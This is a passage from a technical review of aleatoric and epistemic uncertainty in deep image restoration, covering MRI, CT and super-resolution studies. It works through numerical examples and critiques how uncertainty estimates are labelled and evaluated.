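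Yi and Bessa tested the method on simulated materials, repeating each simulation 100 times to measure the true noise, and on face photographs with several labels each. For the faces, the distance between the predicted and true distributions was 13.5 with cooperative training and 20.4 when the mean and variance were trained together in a Bayesian network. This distance includes errors in both the mean and the noise estimate, but the error of the mean fell by less than 5%, so most of the gain probably came from a better noise estimate. The intervals were still poor, with 55% coverage against a target of 95%.

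For the materials, the calibration error of the epistemic estimate fell from 0.176 to 0.135 with 50 training sequences, but only from 0.022 to 0.020 with 1,000. The method helps most when data are scarce, which is also when the mean is likely to be least accurate.

When Yi and Bessa used a deep ensemble for the third step, the means and noise estimates improved but the epistemic estimate became overconfident. They attribute this to training in the third step being so reliable that networks with different seeds reach nearly the same solution. More reliable training can therefore reduce an ensemble's estimated uncertainty more than its error. Yi and Bessa prefer a Markov chain method for this step.

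Their results for unfamiliar inputs are mixed. In the main text, they report that both estimates rose on image tasks where the test data differed from the training data, and they attribute part of the increase to an undesirable inflation of the aleatoric estimate. In the appendix, they report that the aleatoric estimate stayed stable on one such task, counting cells in test images whose cell counts were outside the training range. Neither result can show whether the aleatoric estimate was right, because the true noise in these images is unknown.

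## Which uncertainty is which in image restoration

A restored pixel can be uncertain because the sensor was noisy, blur or downsampling destroyed detail, we don't know exactly how the camera degraded the image, or the network has seen too few images of this kind. Whether each cause makes the uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic depends on what we hold fixed. The labels below assume that the degraded image and the kind of training pair are fixed, but that the developer can collect more pairs of that kind.

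### The sources of doubt

Sensor noise causes aleatoric uncertainty. A network can learn from more training pairs how strong the noise usually is, but not what the noise was in a given photograph. Averaging two exposures would halve the noise variance, but it would also change the network's input.

Downsampling and blur also cause aleatoric uncertainty because they remove detail. Downsampling discards some patterns completely, such as the difference between two pixels when a camera records only their average. Blur often weakens fine patterns without erasing them, and noise then hides what is left. Suppose the strength of a fine stripe pattern is normally distributed with variance 1, and blur reduces the pattern to 1% of its strength. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 99% of the variance in pattern strength remains after the measurement. With a standard deviation of 0.001,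 only about 1% remains.

When the degradation is unknown, whether the uncertainty it causes is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the training data. Suppose a clean pixel is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the camera's noise has a variance of either 0.25 or 1, with equal probability. Given a reading of 2, the clean pixel's variance is 0.46, of which 0.09 comes from not knowing the noise level. If the training pairs contain both levels equally often, adding more such pairs will not remove the 0.09, so it is aleatoric. Giving the model a larger piece of the photograph might remove it, because the noise level can be estimated from smooth areas.

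Now suppose the developer simulated only the weaker noise but the real camera has the stronger noise. The network multiplies each reading by 0.8, which is right for the weaker noise, and reports a variance of 0.2. Its mean squared error on the real camera is 0.68, while the best possible network would have 0.5. The avoidable 0.18 is epistemic, and training pairs from the real camera would remove it. An ensemble trained on the simulated noise would show almost none of it, because every member would learn the same factor of 0.8.

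Content that is scarce in the training data causes epistemic uncertainty. More training pairs from the same source reduce it, but slowly if the content appears in only one image in a thousand. Unfamiliar content, such as a tumour shown to a network trained on healthy brains, also causes epistemic uncertainty, but reducing it requires images from another source. Scarce or unfamiliar content can still be easy to restore. For example, a uniform patch has little detail to lose, even if the network has seen few or none like it.

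| Source of doubt | Label | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Aleatoric | Longer or repeated exposures |
| Detail lost to blur or downsampling | Aleatoric | A sharper or additional measurement |
| Unknown degradation that varies in the training data | Aleatoric | Measuring the degradation |
| Degradation missing from the training data | Epistemic | Pairs with that degradation |
| Scarce content | Epistemic | More pairs of the same kind |
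| Unfamiliar content | Epistemic | Pairs from another source |

### Two names for lost detail

Authors disagree mainly about how to classify the uncertainty caused by lost detail. *Bayesian Image Quality Transfer with CNNs* (Tanno, Worrall and colleagues, 2017) defines "intrinsic uncertainty" as the irreducible variance of the mapping from low to high resolution, which exists because many sharp images correspond to one coarse image. A longer follow-up, *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning for Safer Neuroimage Enhancement* (Tanno, Worrall and colleagues, 2019), equates this term with aleatoric uncertainty. *Probabilistic Residual Learning for Aleatoric Uncertainty in Image Restoration* (Zhang and Jin, 2019) likewise calls aleatoric uncertainty an intrinsic property of ill-posed problems, and reserves "epistemic" for what Bayesian neural networks measure.

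Yu, Franchi and colleagues (2023), in *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression*, estimate both kinds of uncertainty when predicting distance from a photograph, but only the aleatoric kind for super-resolution, where they argue that the definition of epistemic uncertainty is "rather vague". Uncertainty about the weights is just as well defined in super-resolution as in distance estimation, but estimates of it are harder to test. In the distance task, they could check whether the estimate was high for the sky, because the laser scanner that supplied the training distances never measures any there. In super-resolution, every pixel has a target, so no region is unfamiliar in the same obvious way.

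Gitiaux, Maloney and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Super-Resolution of Solar Magnetograms*, treated the ambiguity as epistemic. They smoothed and shrank magnetograms, which are images of the Sun's magnetic field, from a solar telescope. They then trained a network to recover the originals, with 20% dropout in every layer and a learned variance for every pixel. They ran the network 500 times with dropout on and interpreted the spread of the outputs as the range of high-resolution images that could explain the input. They interpreted the learned variance as noise.

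Their main evidence is that the outputs of two dropout runs differed clearly at high resolution but less after shrinking. Two originals that fit the same input would look exactly alike after shrinking, but these outputs still differed. Shrinking also reduces differences that have nothing to do with lost detail. If the differences at neighbouring pixels are unrelated, averaging blocks of four pixels halves their standard deviation.

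The dropout spread was also larger where the magnetic field was strong. Gitiaux and colleagues concluded that super-resolution is more ill-posed in these active regions, although they mention a shortage of training examples as a possible explanation. Dropout itself could also explain the larger spread, because its variance can grow with the predicted value.

The map they called noise probably includes most of the uncertainty about the lost detail. They made each input by smoothing and averaging its target, so the learned variance estimates how much the sharp values vary among magnetograms that look the same after shrinking, plus the noise in the original magnetograms. In active regions, this variance was about ten times as large as elsewhere and exceeded the dropout variance.

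*Local Epistemic Uncertainty Guided Active Sampling for Plug-and-play Diffusive Image Restoration* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the epistemic label. It works with diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. It labels the noise added during this process aleatoric and the missing information epistemic. The missing information lies mainly in the null space, the set of all patterns that the measurement does not register. In the two-pixel problem, the missing information is the difference between the pixels.

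They measure the missing information by the covariance of the clean image given the current noisy one, which they calculate from a single trained model using a version of the identity that gives a pixel's variance from the derivative of a denoiser. This covariance therefore describes how much the plausible images vary, not the plausible networks, and it would remain with unlimited training data. They use it to decide where to smooth more strongly and which steps to skip, and they report better restorations in less time. This use depends only on where the image is still uncertain, so it works the same whether the uncertainty is called aleatoric or epistemic.

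| Work | Label for lost detail | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tanno and colleagues | Aleatoric | Learned variance |
| Zhang and Jin | Aleatoric | Spread of samples from one network |
| Yu and colleagues | Aleatoric | Learned variance |
| Gitiaux and colleagues | Epistemic | Spread of dropout runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Epistemic | Image covariance from one diffusion model |

### The case for calling it epistemic

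The best argument for the epistemic label is that a further measurement would remove the doubt. The scene had one definite appearance when the camera took the picture, just as "kichwa" has one definite meaning. A sharper lens would reveal the missing detail, as a dictionary would reveal the meaning. The label also fits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, under which uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it. A radiologist, for example, may be able to reduce it by calling the patient back for a longer scan.

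However, the argument applies equally to sensor noise. The noise-free brightness of each pixel also had a definite value, and averaging a hundred exposures would divide the noise variance by a hundred. If uncertainty counts as epistemic whenever further measurements could reduce it, nearly all uncertainty in restoration is epistemic. The term then no longer distinguishes uncertainty that more training would reduce from uncertainty that more data from the scan would reduce.

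Calling lost detail epistemic can also lead people to measure it with ensembles or dropout, the usual tools for epistemic uncertainty. These give low values if every network has learned the same blurred average of the plausible images, even when the camera lost a lot of detail.

The two meanings can appear in a single paper. *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model* (Chan, Molina and Metzler, 2024) defines epistemic uncertainty as what more training data would reduce, and calls aleatoric uncertainty irreducible "for a given measurement process". It also suggests using epistemic uncertainty to decide where to build weather stations. A new station would eventually provide training data, but it would immediately add a measurement to each forecast, which reduces aleatoric uncertainty by the paper's definition.

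For trained restoration networks, "aleatoric" is therefore the more useful label for lost detail, as long as authors state that the measurement is fixed. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) does this by describing the ambiguity as irreducible under the forward operator, the mathematical description of the degradation.

### Two uncertainties in a brain scan

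Tanno and colleagues did the most complete early study of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in image restoration. They worked with diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through brain tissue. Each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, holds six numbers that describe this movement. Research scanners produce sharp diffusion images but ordinary hospital scanners do not, so the team aimed to double the resolution in every direction.

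They took high-resolution scans of 16 healthy adults, twice as many as in their 2017 paper, and shrank them in software. From each person they drew 8,000 pairs of small blocks and kept half for validation. One network predicts the mean of each output value and a second predicts the variance. They trained the two together on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, so the second network estimates intrinsic uncertainty.

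For uncertainty about the weights, which they call parameter uncertainty, they used variational dropout in both networks. Instead of switching units off at a fixed rate, this gives each weight a normal distribution,

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta,\ \alpha\eta^2),$$

where training adjusts both the mean η and the dropout rate α. A weight that the data determine well can end up with a small α, and one that hardly matters with a large α. To restore a scan, they drew 200 sets of weights and ran the networks once with each. The law of total variance then separates the intrinsic part from the parameter part.

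Doctors and researchers often look at quantities calculated from the six numbers, such as the mean diffusivity, the average rate at which water spreads. To split the uncertainty of such a quantity, Tanno and colleagues drew ten images from the predicted distribution for each of the 200 sets of weights and calculated the quantity for every image. The variation within each group of ten gives the intrinsic part, and the variation between the groups' averages gives the parameter part.

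The two additions also affected accuracy. These are the root mean squared errors for the six numbers on 16 new people, in units of 10⁻⁴ mm²/s:

| Model | Inside the brain | At its edge |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 6.212 | 13.609 |
| With learned variance | 6.135 | 15.469 |
| With variational dropout | 6.194 | 13.412 |
| With both | 6.121 | 13.591 |

Learning the variance improved results by about 1% in the brain's interior but made them 14% worse at the edge. Tanno and colleagues attribute the loss at the edge to the likelihood, which gives less weight to regions with high predicted variance. Adding variational dropout removed that loss and kept the improvement in the interior.

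### An easy cyst that the network had never seen

One of the new people had a small arachnoid cyst, a harmless sac of fluid, in the middle of the brain. The inside of the cyst is nearly uniform, so it is easy to restore. The error and the intrinsic uncertainty were both low there, and the intrinsic uncertainty was higher at the cyst's boundary. But the parameter uncertainty was high inside the cyst, as expected, since such uniform areas are rare in healthy brains.

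The total uncertainty would not have shown that the cyst was unfamiliar, because intrinsic uncertainty dominated it. Tanno and colleagues had to plot parameter uncertainty on a scale five times finer to make it visible. The cyst also shows that high epistemic uncertainty does not imply a large error. The network had little evidence about this kind of tissue but still made a good prediction.

They then trained the same model on datasets of different sizes and restored the same brain. The parameter uncertainty fell as the training set grew, while the intrinsic uncertainty stayed roughly constant. When they replaced variational dropout with ordinary dropout at a fixed rate, the parameter uncertainty hardly changed with training set size. They suggest that the preset rate largely determines the spread, which agrees with the theory of fixed dropout. The experiment supports their labels, but it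 provides maps of one person's brain rather than measurements over many people.

Results for patients are harder to interpret. In a patient with a brain tumour, parameter uncertainty was high in the tumour's core and in speckled artefacts, neither of which the training data contained. But intrinsic uncertainty was also high in the core and in the swelling around it. No high-resolution scan existed to show whether the tumour was hard to restore. The variance network had never been trained on a tumour, so its output there was extrapolated from healthy tissue. In a patient with multiple sclerosis, the two uncertainties differed more. Parameter uncertainty was high in much of the damaged tissue, while intrinsic uncertainty was high mostly where brain structures meet fluid.

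"Intrinsic" also has a narrower meaning in this study than the word suggests. The network predicts each block of 2 × 2 × 2 voxels from only 5 × 5 × 5 voxels of the coarse scan, so its intrinsic uncertainty is what remains given those voxels alone. A network that used a larger region of the same scan might reduce this uncertainty, for example by using the path of a nerve bundle across the brain.

Tanno and colleagues recommend the usual remedies: more training data when parameter uncertainty is high, and abstention or caution when intrinsic uncertainty is high. They also acknowledge weaknesses in their model. It treats output values as independent, and the images it samples vary too little to show several distinct versions of a structure.

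### When one network produces many images

Generative models can output a different sharp, complete image on each run, rather than a mean and a variance. Zhang and Jin did this for denoising with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that takes a short list of random numbers z as an extra input. A large network processes the noisy image once, and a small one combines the result with z to predict the noise. Subtracting this noise from the input gives one plausible clean image, and a new z gives another. Only the small network has to run again, so extra samples take little computation.

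Zhang and Jin train the model to match the distribution of clean images for each noisy one, so each value of its random input selects an image. The epistemic neural networks described earlier also take a random input, but each value selects a hypothesis about how images and degradations are related.

A diffusion model usually gives more detailed samples. During training, a program adds noise to clean images, and the network learns to estimate that noise. For restoration, the network can also receive the degraded image. The model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, and different starting noise leads to different restored images. If the model is accurate, these images are samples from the posterior over clean images given the degraded one.

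All the samples come from one network with fixed weights, so their spread is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, even though it resembles the spread of an ensemble. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty needs several sets of weights. With M sets of weights and N samples from each, let y_ij be the j-th image from the i-th set. For each pixel, the two parts are then

$$\text{aleatoric} \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{Var}_j(y_{ij}), \qquad \text{epistemic} \approx \mathrm{Var}_i\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_{ij}\Big).$$

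Too few samples make the epistemic estimate too high. The average of N random images is still slightly random, which adds about 1/N of the aleatoric variance to the epistemic estimate. With an aleatoric variance of 0.5 and 100 samples, this adds 0.005. In the two-pixel problem with 100 training pairs, that would raise the estimate of epistemic variance from 0.01 to 0.015.

The accuracy of the samples' spread also depends on the sampler. Many restoration methods use a diffusion model trained only on clean images and account for the degradation approximately during sampling. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* cites a comparison in which such methods restored images about equally well but gave qualitatively different variances. At most one of these variances can be right, so good restorations don't show that the uncertainty map is accurate.

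### Many diffusion models from one

Training ten diffusion models takes about ten times as long as training one. Chan and colleagues avoid this by training a hyper-network, a network that takes a random input and outputs the weights of a diffusion model. Each input gives different weights, so one training run provides as many models as the developer wants.

They tested the method on computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs a slice of the body from X-ray views at many angles. They simulated noisy scans with only 45 views, using 1,000 lung images for training and 200 for validation. Each method used ten sets of weights and drew 100 samples with each set.

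| Method | Training time | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout in one diffusion model | 47 minutes | 30.25 dB |
| Ten separate diffusion models | 441 minutes | 34.95 dB |
| Hyper-network | 49 minutes | 35.16 dB |

The epistemic estimate was tested on one image with artificial metal implants added along the spine. The epistemic maps from the hyper-network and from the ten separate models highlighted the implants, while the dropout map did not. Epistemic maps should highlight unfamiliar content, but one image with very conspicuous metal is an easy test.

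On a simpler problem, the aleatoric estimates could be compared with the true noise variance. The target was a sine curve plus noise with a variance of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 or 0.64. With 500 training examples, the estimates were 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.64, respectively. The estimate was twice the true value at the lowest noise level and close to it at the others.

The epistemic estimates look less reliable. Chan and colleagues kept the noise variance at 0.01 and increased the training set from 100 to 800 examples. The estimate fell about a hundredfold, from 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which they present as the expected trend. But eight times as much data should reduce the variance only about eightfold. Even a model that learned only one constant from 800 such examples would have a variance of 0.01/800, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, about seven times their estimate. They drew 10,000 samples from each set of weights,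 so sampling noise alone would contribute at least 10⁻⁶ to the estimate.

The training objective may explain why the estimate is too low. Chan and colleagues minimise the average squared error over the hyper-network's random inputs, and argue that the weights remain varied because many settings fit the data. But the objective does not favour varied weights, since the average error is equally low if every random input gives the same best network. The variety that remains therefore depends on how training happens to go, much as it does in a deep ensemble.

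Chan and colleagues also describe aleatoric uncertainty in restoration as the variance of the measurement noise. That is correct for the sine curve, where the noise is in the target, but not for CT, where the noise is in the measurement. In CT, the remaining uncertainty also depends on which views are missing and how much lungs vary, so a scan with only two views would leave most of the image uncertain even without noise.

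Later papers continue this work. *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025) applies conformal calibration to generative image reconstruction, and *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) focuses on uncertainty about the model.

### Why realistic images have larger errors

A sample from a good generative model looks like a real photograph, whereas the average of many samples looks blurred. But the sample is usually further from the original. Given the degraded image x, the sample ŷ and the true image y are two independent draws from the same distribution, so for each pixel

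$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y - y \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x) + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x).$$

Showing a random plausible image instead of the average one doubles the squared error, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. In the two-pixel problem, the squared error per pixel rises from 0.5 to 1.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a more general version. They measure uncertainty by entropy power, which for an image with d pixel values is

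$$N(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2h(y \mid x)/d},$$

where h is the entropy. If the plausible images are normally distributed and their pixels are independent with equal variance, the entropy power is simply that variance. They call N(y|x) the inherent uncertainty of the restoration problem. Perceptual quality is perfect when the restored images have the same distribution as the plausible originals for every x.

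They prove that the entropy power of a restoration method's error is at least the inherent uncertainty, and at least twice that if the method has perfect perceptual quality. For normally distributed images, perfect perceptual quality exactly doubles the minimum. In the earlier denoising example, where a clean pixel has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the minimum rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Between these extremes, it increases with perceptual quality.

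Cohen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is more severe for larger images. When the Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between the two distributions, is fixed at 1, their lower bound is 1.70 times the inherent uncertainty with 64 pixel values and 1.94 times with 2,048. But the bound depends only on the divergence divided by the number of pixel values. Fixing the total at 1 therefore requires a smaller divergence per pixel value in a larger image, which explains the whole increase.

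Entropy power can also be zero when individual pixels are uncertain. For example, when a noise-free camera records only the average of two pixels, each pixel has a variance of 0.5, but all the plausible pairs lie on a line. The theorem's bound of twice the entropy power is then zero, which is not useful, although the doubling of the variance still holds.

Cohen and colleagues compared 16 ways of enlarging photographs fourfold, from simple interpolation to diffusion models. They could not measure the entropy of whole images, so they used an upper bound based on the covariance of the errors. No method combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. They found the same pattern when they used diffusion models to fill in missing parts of images, though the uncertainty of those models differed by only about 3%.

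The theorem concerns ideal methods that know the true distribution, so it involves no epistemic uncertainty. The inherent uncertainty is aleatoric, but the extra error comes from the method's random choice among the plausible images. Averaging many samples removes this extra error without information about the camera or more training data, but it blurs the image. A hospital could therefore show doctors a realistic sample but take measurements, such as the brightness of a lesion, from the average.

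## How evaluations of restoration models mix the two up

Researchers usually test an uncertainty map against the actual errors of the restored images. Those errors have both aleatoric and epistemic causes. A map that agrees with them may be a good estimate of the total uncertainty, but the agreement doesn't show that the map is correctly labelled as aleatoric or epistemic.

### What the usual tests compare

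| Test | What the evaluator compares | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the error map | Uncertainty and error, pixel by pixel | Whether uncertainty is high where total error is high |
| Discarding uncertain pixels first | The average error of the pixels that remain | Whether uncertainty ranks pixels by total error |
| Binned calibration error | Average predicted variance and average squared error, in groups of pixels with similar predicted variance | Whether the predicted variance has the size of the total error |
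| Interval coverage | The stated level, such as 90%, and the share of true values inside | Whether the intervals are wide enough for the total error |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Uncertainty for familiar and unfamiliar images | Whether uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar images |

The first four tests depend only on the total error. Suppose a two-pixel network trained on 100 pairs gives an aleatoric variance of 0.01 and an epistemic variance of 0.5 at a = 1, when the true values are the other way round. Its predictive variance is still 0.51, so it does as well on these tests as a network with the correct values.

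The tests have other weaknesses. Dividing every variance by a thousand changes neither the correlation nor the ranking. A constant variance map has zero binned calibration error if its value equals the mean squared error. Coverage is insensitive to small components, so at a = 1, leaving out the epistemic variance lowers the coverage of a 90% interval only to 89.7%.

Even a perfect uncertainty map correlates only partly with the errors, because each pixel's error is a single random draw. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation can't exceed 0.58 between a perfect variance map and the squared errors, or 0.80 between a perfect map of standard deviations and the absolute errors. A correlation of 0.5 can therefore be a good result for single pixels.

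Detecting unfamiliar inputs is the only one of the five tests aimed at epistemic uncertainty, but a map of total uncertainty can pass it if the unfamiliar images are also harder to restore. For example, a network trained on sky would probably give grass a higher aleatoric variance. The cyst in Tanno and colleagues' brain scans is a better test case because it was unfamiliar but easy to restore, so the total uncertainty did not reveal it.

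### A correct estimate that looks badly calibrated

The most common mistake is to compare an epistemic estimate alone with the total error. In the two-pixel problem with 100 training pairs and a = 1, the correct epistemic variance is 0.01 and the mean squared error is 0.51, so a developer who compares them would wrongly conclude that the estimate is 51 times too small. A 90% epistemic interval is meant to contain the true mean, and it would do so 90% of the time if the developer repeated the training on many fresh datasets. Because it extends only 0.16 either side of the prediction, it contains the true pixel only 18% of the time.

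Correlation is just as misleading here. Over typical pictures, the correct epistemic variance correlates at about 0.01 with the squared error. The correct aleatoric variance is 0.5 for every picture, so it can't correlate with the squared error at all.

A developer might respond by multiplying every epistemic variance by 51. The result matches the expected squared error at a = 1, but at a = 3 it is 4.6 instead of 0.59.

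Raising the dropout rate has a similar effect. Suppose the developer applies dropout only after training, and scales the input up when it is kept so that the average prediction is still a. With a dropout rate of one third, the network outputs 1.5a two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.5a². At a = 1 this is 0.5, almost the same as the squared error, so the estimate looks well calibrated for such pictures. But it approximates the aleatoric variance, and it would still be 0.5 after 10,000 training pairs, when the true epistemic variance is 0.0001. Anyone who took the label "epistemic" literally would collect more data to remove uncertainty that comes from the camera.

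### Predicting MRI errors with dropout

In *Learning to Predict Error for MRI Reconstruction*, Hu, Pezzotti and Welling (2020) tested how well several methods predict the absolute error at each pixel. They reconstructed knee scans from the public fastMRI dataset as if the scanner had skipped measurements to run four or eight times faster. For dropout, they trained networks at four rates and ran each network 50 times per scan. They then multiplied each method's uncertainty by a single factor, chosen on separate scans to match the actual errors as closely as possible.

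They also trained a second network to predict the first network's error directly. In this table, the "miss" is the average difference between the predicted and actual absolute error, in millionths of the image's brightness unit:

| Method | PSNR, 4x | Miss, 4x | PSNR, 8x | Miss, 8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 5% | 38.46 dB | 1.98 | 35.51 dB | 2.74 |
| Dropout, 10% | 38.07 dB | 2.06 | 35.22 dB | 2.84 |
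| Dropout, 20% | 37.58 dB | 2.25 | 34.55 dB | 3.10 |
| Dropout, 50% | 35.91 dB | 2.81 | 32.09 dB | 4.20 |
| Error network | 38.87 dB | 1.77 | 35.62 dB | 2.54 |

At higher dropout rates, the error was predicted less accurately, but the restored images were also worse. From the lowest rate to the highest, the gap between predicted and actual error grew by 42% at fourfold acceleration and 53% at eightfold. Based on the PSNR figures, the typical restoration error itself grew by about 34% and 48%. Most of the decline in prediction accuracy may therefore come from having larger errors to predict, so the comparison doesn't show which dropout rate gives the best epistemic estimate.

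Hu and colleagues explain the error network's advantage with a formula that splits the expected squared error into noise, variance and bias, much like the one from Jiménez and colleagues. They call the bias "systematic error" and argue that the usual predictive variance underestimates the error because it omits this term. This is true of the exact variances, but a variance learned from residuals also absorbs some of the shared error, as in the two-pixel network with the halved slope.

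Their formula also assumes that the degraded image determines the clean one. In the two-pixel problem, the discarded difference between the pixels would then count as systematic error. They say a better model or optimiser can reduce systematic error, but no model can recover that difference. Some of what they call systematic error in MRI is probably aleatoric uncertainty about the skipped measurements, and dropout isn't designed to estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

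The error network is a good choice for a hospital that only wants to know how wrong each pixel might be. Because the network learns from total errors, its output doesn't show why a pixel is uncertain. Some of the full scans used as targets were noisy too, so part of the measured error was noise in the target.

### Averages over whole images

In *NPB-REC*, Khawaled and Freiman (2022) report a correlation of 0.94 between uncertainty and error, well above the limits for single pixels. They compared each image's average standard deviation with its mean squared error. Averaging over tens of thousands of pixels removes most of the randomness in the errors. The result shows that the method can identify badly reconstructed brain scans, but not that it can identify which pixels within a scan are wrong.

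Their method adds random noise to the gradients during training and saves the network's weights at nine points near the end of the run. They use the spread of the nine resulting reconstructions as the uncertainty estimate. They describe this as sampling from the posterior over weights, which would make the spread epistemic. However, they chose the strength of the noise themselves, and their loss was a measure of image similarity instead of a negative log-likelihood, so the size of the spread need not reflect the amount of training data. A correlation can't show whether the spread is too large or too small overall.

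Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.91 in the same test, with a drop rate of only 0.1% because higher rates made training unstable. The two methods are quite different but scored nearly the same, which suggests that the images differed so much in difficulty that many measures of spread would have ranked them well.

Li and Liu (2021), in *3D High-Quality Magnetic Resonance Image Restoration in Clinics Using Deep Learning*, tested evidential regression on brain super-resolution using averages over slices. They argue that epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters in a clinic, because new patients and scanners can differ from the training data. For ten test patients, they fitted curves that predict each slice's PSNR and structural similarity (SSIM, another measure of image quality) from its average epistemic output. Both curves explained more than 80% of the variation (R² above 0.8). About 95%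 of the slices from 40 further patients fell within the curves' 95% prediction intervals.

This is useful evidence that the output can predict image quality when no sharp original exists. But all the patients came from the same research dataset as the training images, so the test included no new scanner and no anatomy chosen to be unfamiliar. In familiar brains, much of the error should be aleatoric, because it comes from detail lost when the images were shrunk. An output that follows this error so closely may be estimating total uncertainty. That would fit the earlier analysis of evidential regression, in which unavoidable errors increase the epistemic share. Slices also differ in how much brain they contain, and those that are mostly black background should have both low error and low uncertainty.

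Li and Liu judged the aleatoric output only by eye, without comparing it with repeated scans or any other measure of noise. The output was spread over the whole image, including the background.

### Faster scans are both more ambiguous and less familiar

MRI studies often test uncertainty by increasing the acceleration, the factor by which the scanner shortens the scan. A faster scan records less data, so more images fit it, which increases aleatoric uncertainty. If the network trained only on slower scans, the faster ones are also unfamiliar, which increases epistemic uncertainty. Khawaled and Freiman trained at fourfold acceleration and found higher uncertainty at eightfold, but either cause could explain the increase.

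The earlier denoising example separates the two effects. Suppose its weaker noise comes from a slow exposure and its stronger noise from one four times as fast. The best network for each speed, used at either speed, gives these errors:

| Trained on | Tested on | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Slow exposures | Slow exposures | 0.20 |
| Fast exposures | Fast exposures | 0.50 |
| Slow exposures | Fast exposures | 0.68 |

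When the developer switches the slow network to fast exposures, the network's error rises by 0.48. Of this, 0.30 comes from extra ambiguity that no training could remove, and training on fast exposures would remove the other 0.18. Measuring the two parts separately requires a second network trained on fast exposures.

In *Uncertainty Estimation and Propagation in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, Fischer, Küstner and Baumgartner (2023) trained one set of models on knee scans at 4x, 8x and 16x acceleration and another on 4x scans only, then tested both sets at all three accelerations. They describe the uncertainty in the first experiment as mainly aleatoric and say that the second adds an epistemic component at 8x and 16x.

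Their own method, PHiRec, takes random numbers at five levels of resolution and outputs a different plausible image each time, so it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. They compared it with dropout, a learned variance, a combination of the two, an ensemble of 20 networks, and another generative model. They scored each method by the correlation between its uncertainty and the squared error within each image, and they call this correlation calibration.

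PHiRec had the highest correlation in every setting, even when the models were trained only at 4x. Fischer and colleagues found this surprising for an aleatoric method, and suggested that a change of speed adds little epistemic uncertainty. That is plausible, but an aleatoric method would score higher whenever most of the error is aleatoric, whether or not the epistemic part is important. A fairer test of the epistemic maps would use the difference between the two experiments. The avoidable part of the error at 16x can be estimated as the error of the models trained only at 4x minus the error of those trained at every speed.

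They also checked whether the total variance in the images rose with acceleration. PHiRec's rose consistently, but for most of the other models it fell from 4x to 8x, even though their reconstructions got worse. The correlations could not have shown this, because a correlation within one image does not depend on the overall level of uncertainty.

### Networks that choose different textures

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Super-Resolution using ESRGAN*, Adapa, Zullich and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) enlarged photographs from 64 to 256 pixels across with ESRGAN, a super-resolution network trained against a second network that learns to tell its output from real photographs. They produced several outputs for each image, either from ten runs with 10% dropout or from an ensemble of five networks, and they call the spread of these outputs epistemic uncertainty.

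For several example images, they raised a threshold on the ensemble's standard deviation and plotted the average error of the pixels above it. The error rose with the threshold, and they concluded that the uncertainty is a reliable proxy for the error and "decently calibrated". The plots support the first claim for those images. Calibration also requires the standard deviation to be the right size, which a rising curve doesn't show. Their printed formula for the standard deviation divides by the square of the number of outputs instead of the number itself. With five networks, this would make every standard deviation 2.2 times too small, but the curves would still rise.

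The highest uncertainty was in hair, text and the edges of objects, where shrinking had removed fine detail and aleatoric uncertainty should be high. Ensembles of ordinary networks can miss this uncertainty because each member learns the same blurred average, but ESRGAN's training discourages blur, so different members can learn to produce different sharp textures. In the two-pixel problem with a = 1, one network might always output (1.7, 0.3) and another (0.3, 1.7). The variance between them is 0.49 per pixel, close to the aleatoric variance, and would not shrink with more training pairs. Varying the size of the training set could have shown how much of the spread was of this kind, but Adapa and colleagues didn't do this.

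### Correlation and coverage for posterior samplers

Posterior samplers, like the generative models described earlier, draw many plausible clean images for one degraded image. In *What Do Flow-Based Inverse Solvers Approximate?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a sampler based on a flow model, which turns random noise into an image along a fixed path. They drew eight samples per image and compared the samples' standard deviation at each pixel with the error of their average. The correlation was 0.76 for cat photographs and 0.65 for faces, both with a box-shaped region missing, and 0.53 for super-resolution. They explicitly avoid calling the uncertainty calibrated because they did not measure coverage.

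An uncertainty map can easily reach a high correlation with the error when the missing region is a box. Suppose the box covers a quarter of the image, the errors inside it are normally distributed with equal variance, and the rest of the image is restored perfectly. A map that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside then has a correlation of 0.75 with the absolute error, although it encodes only the box's position. The correlation for super-resolution is lower but may be more informative about the sampler, because the missing detail is not confined to a known region.

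Xu and colleagues also used the model trained on cats to restore dogs and wild animals. The correlation for missing boxes was still about 0.7. They present this as a sign of robustness, and the map did still show where the image was missing. But the model had learned the wrong animals, which is an epistemic problem, and the correlation hardly reflected it.

If the samples come from the exact posterior, one sample has twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean, and the average of eight samples has 1.125 times the posterior mean's error. Averaging eight samples should therefore raise PSNR by 2.5 decibels. It rose by 2.0 decibels in one of their experiments and by 2.4 in another, so the samples may vary slightly too little.

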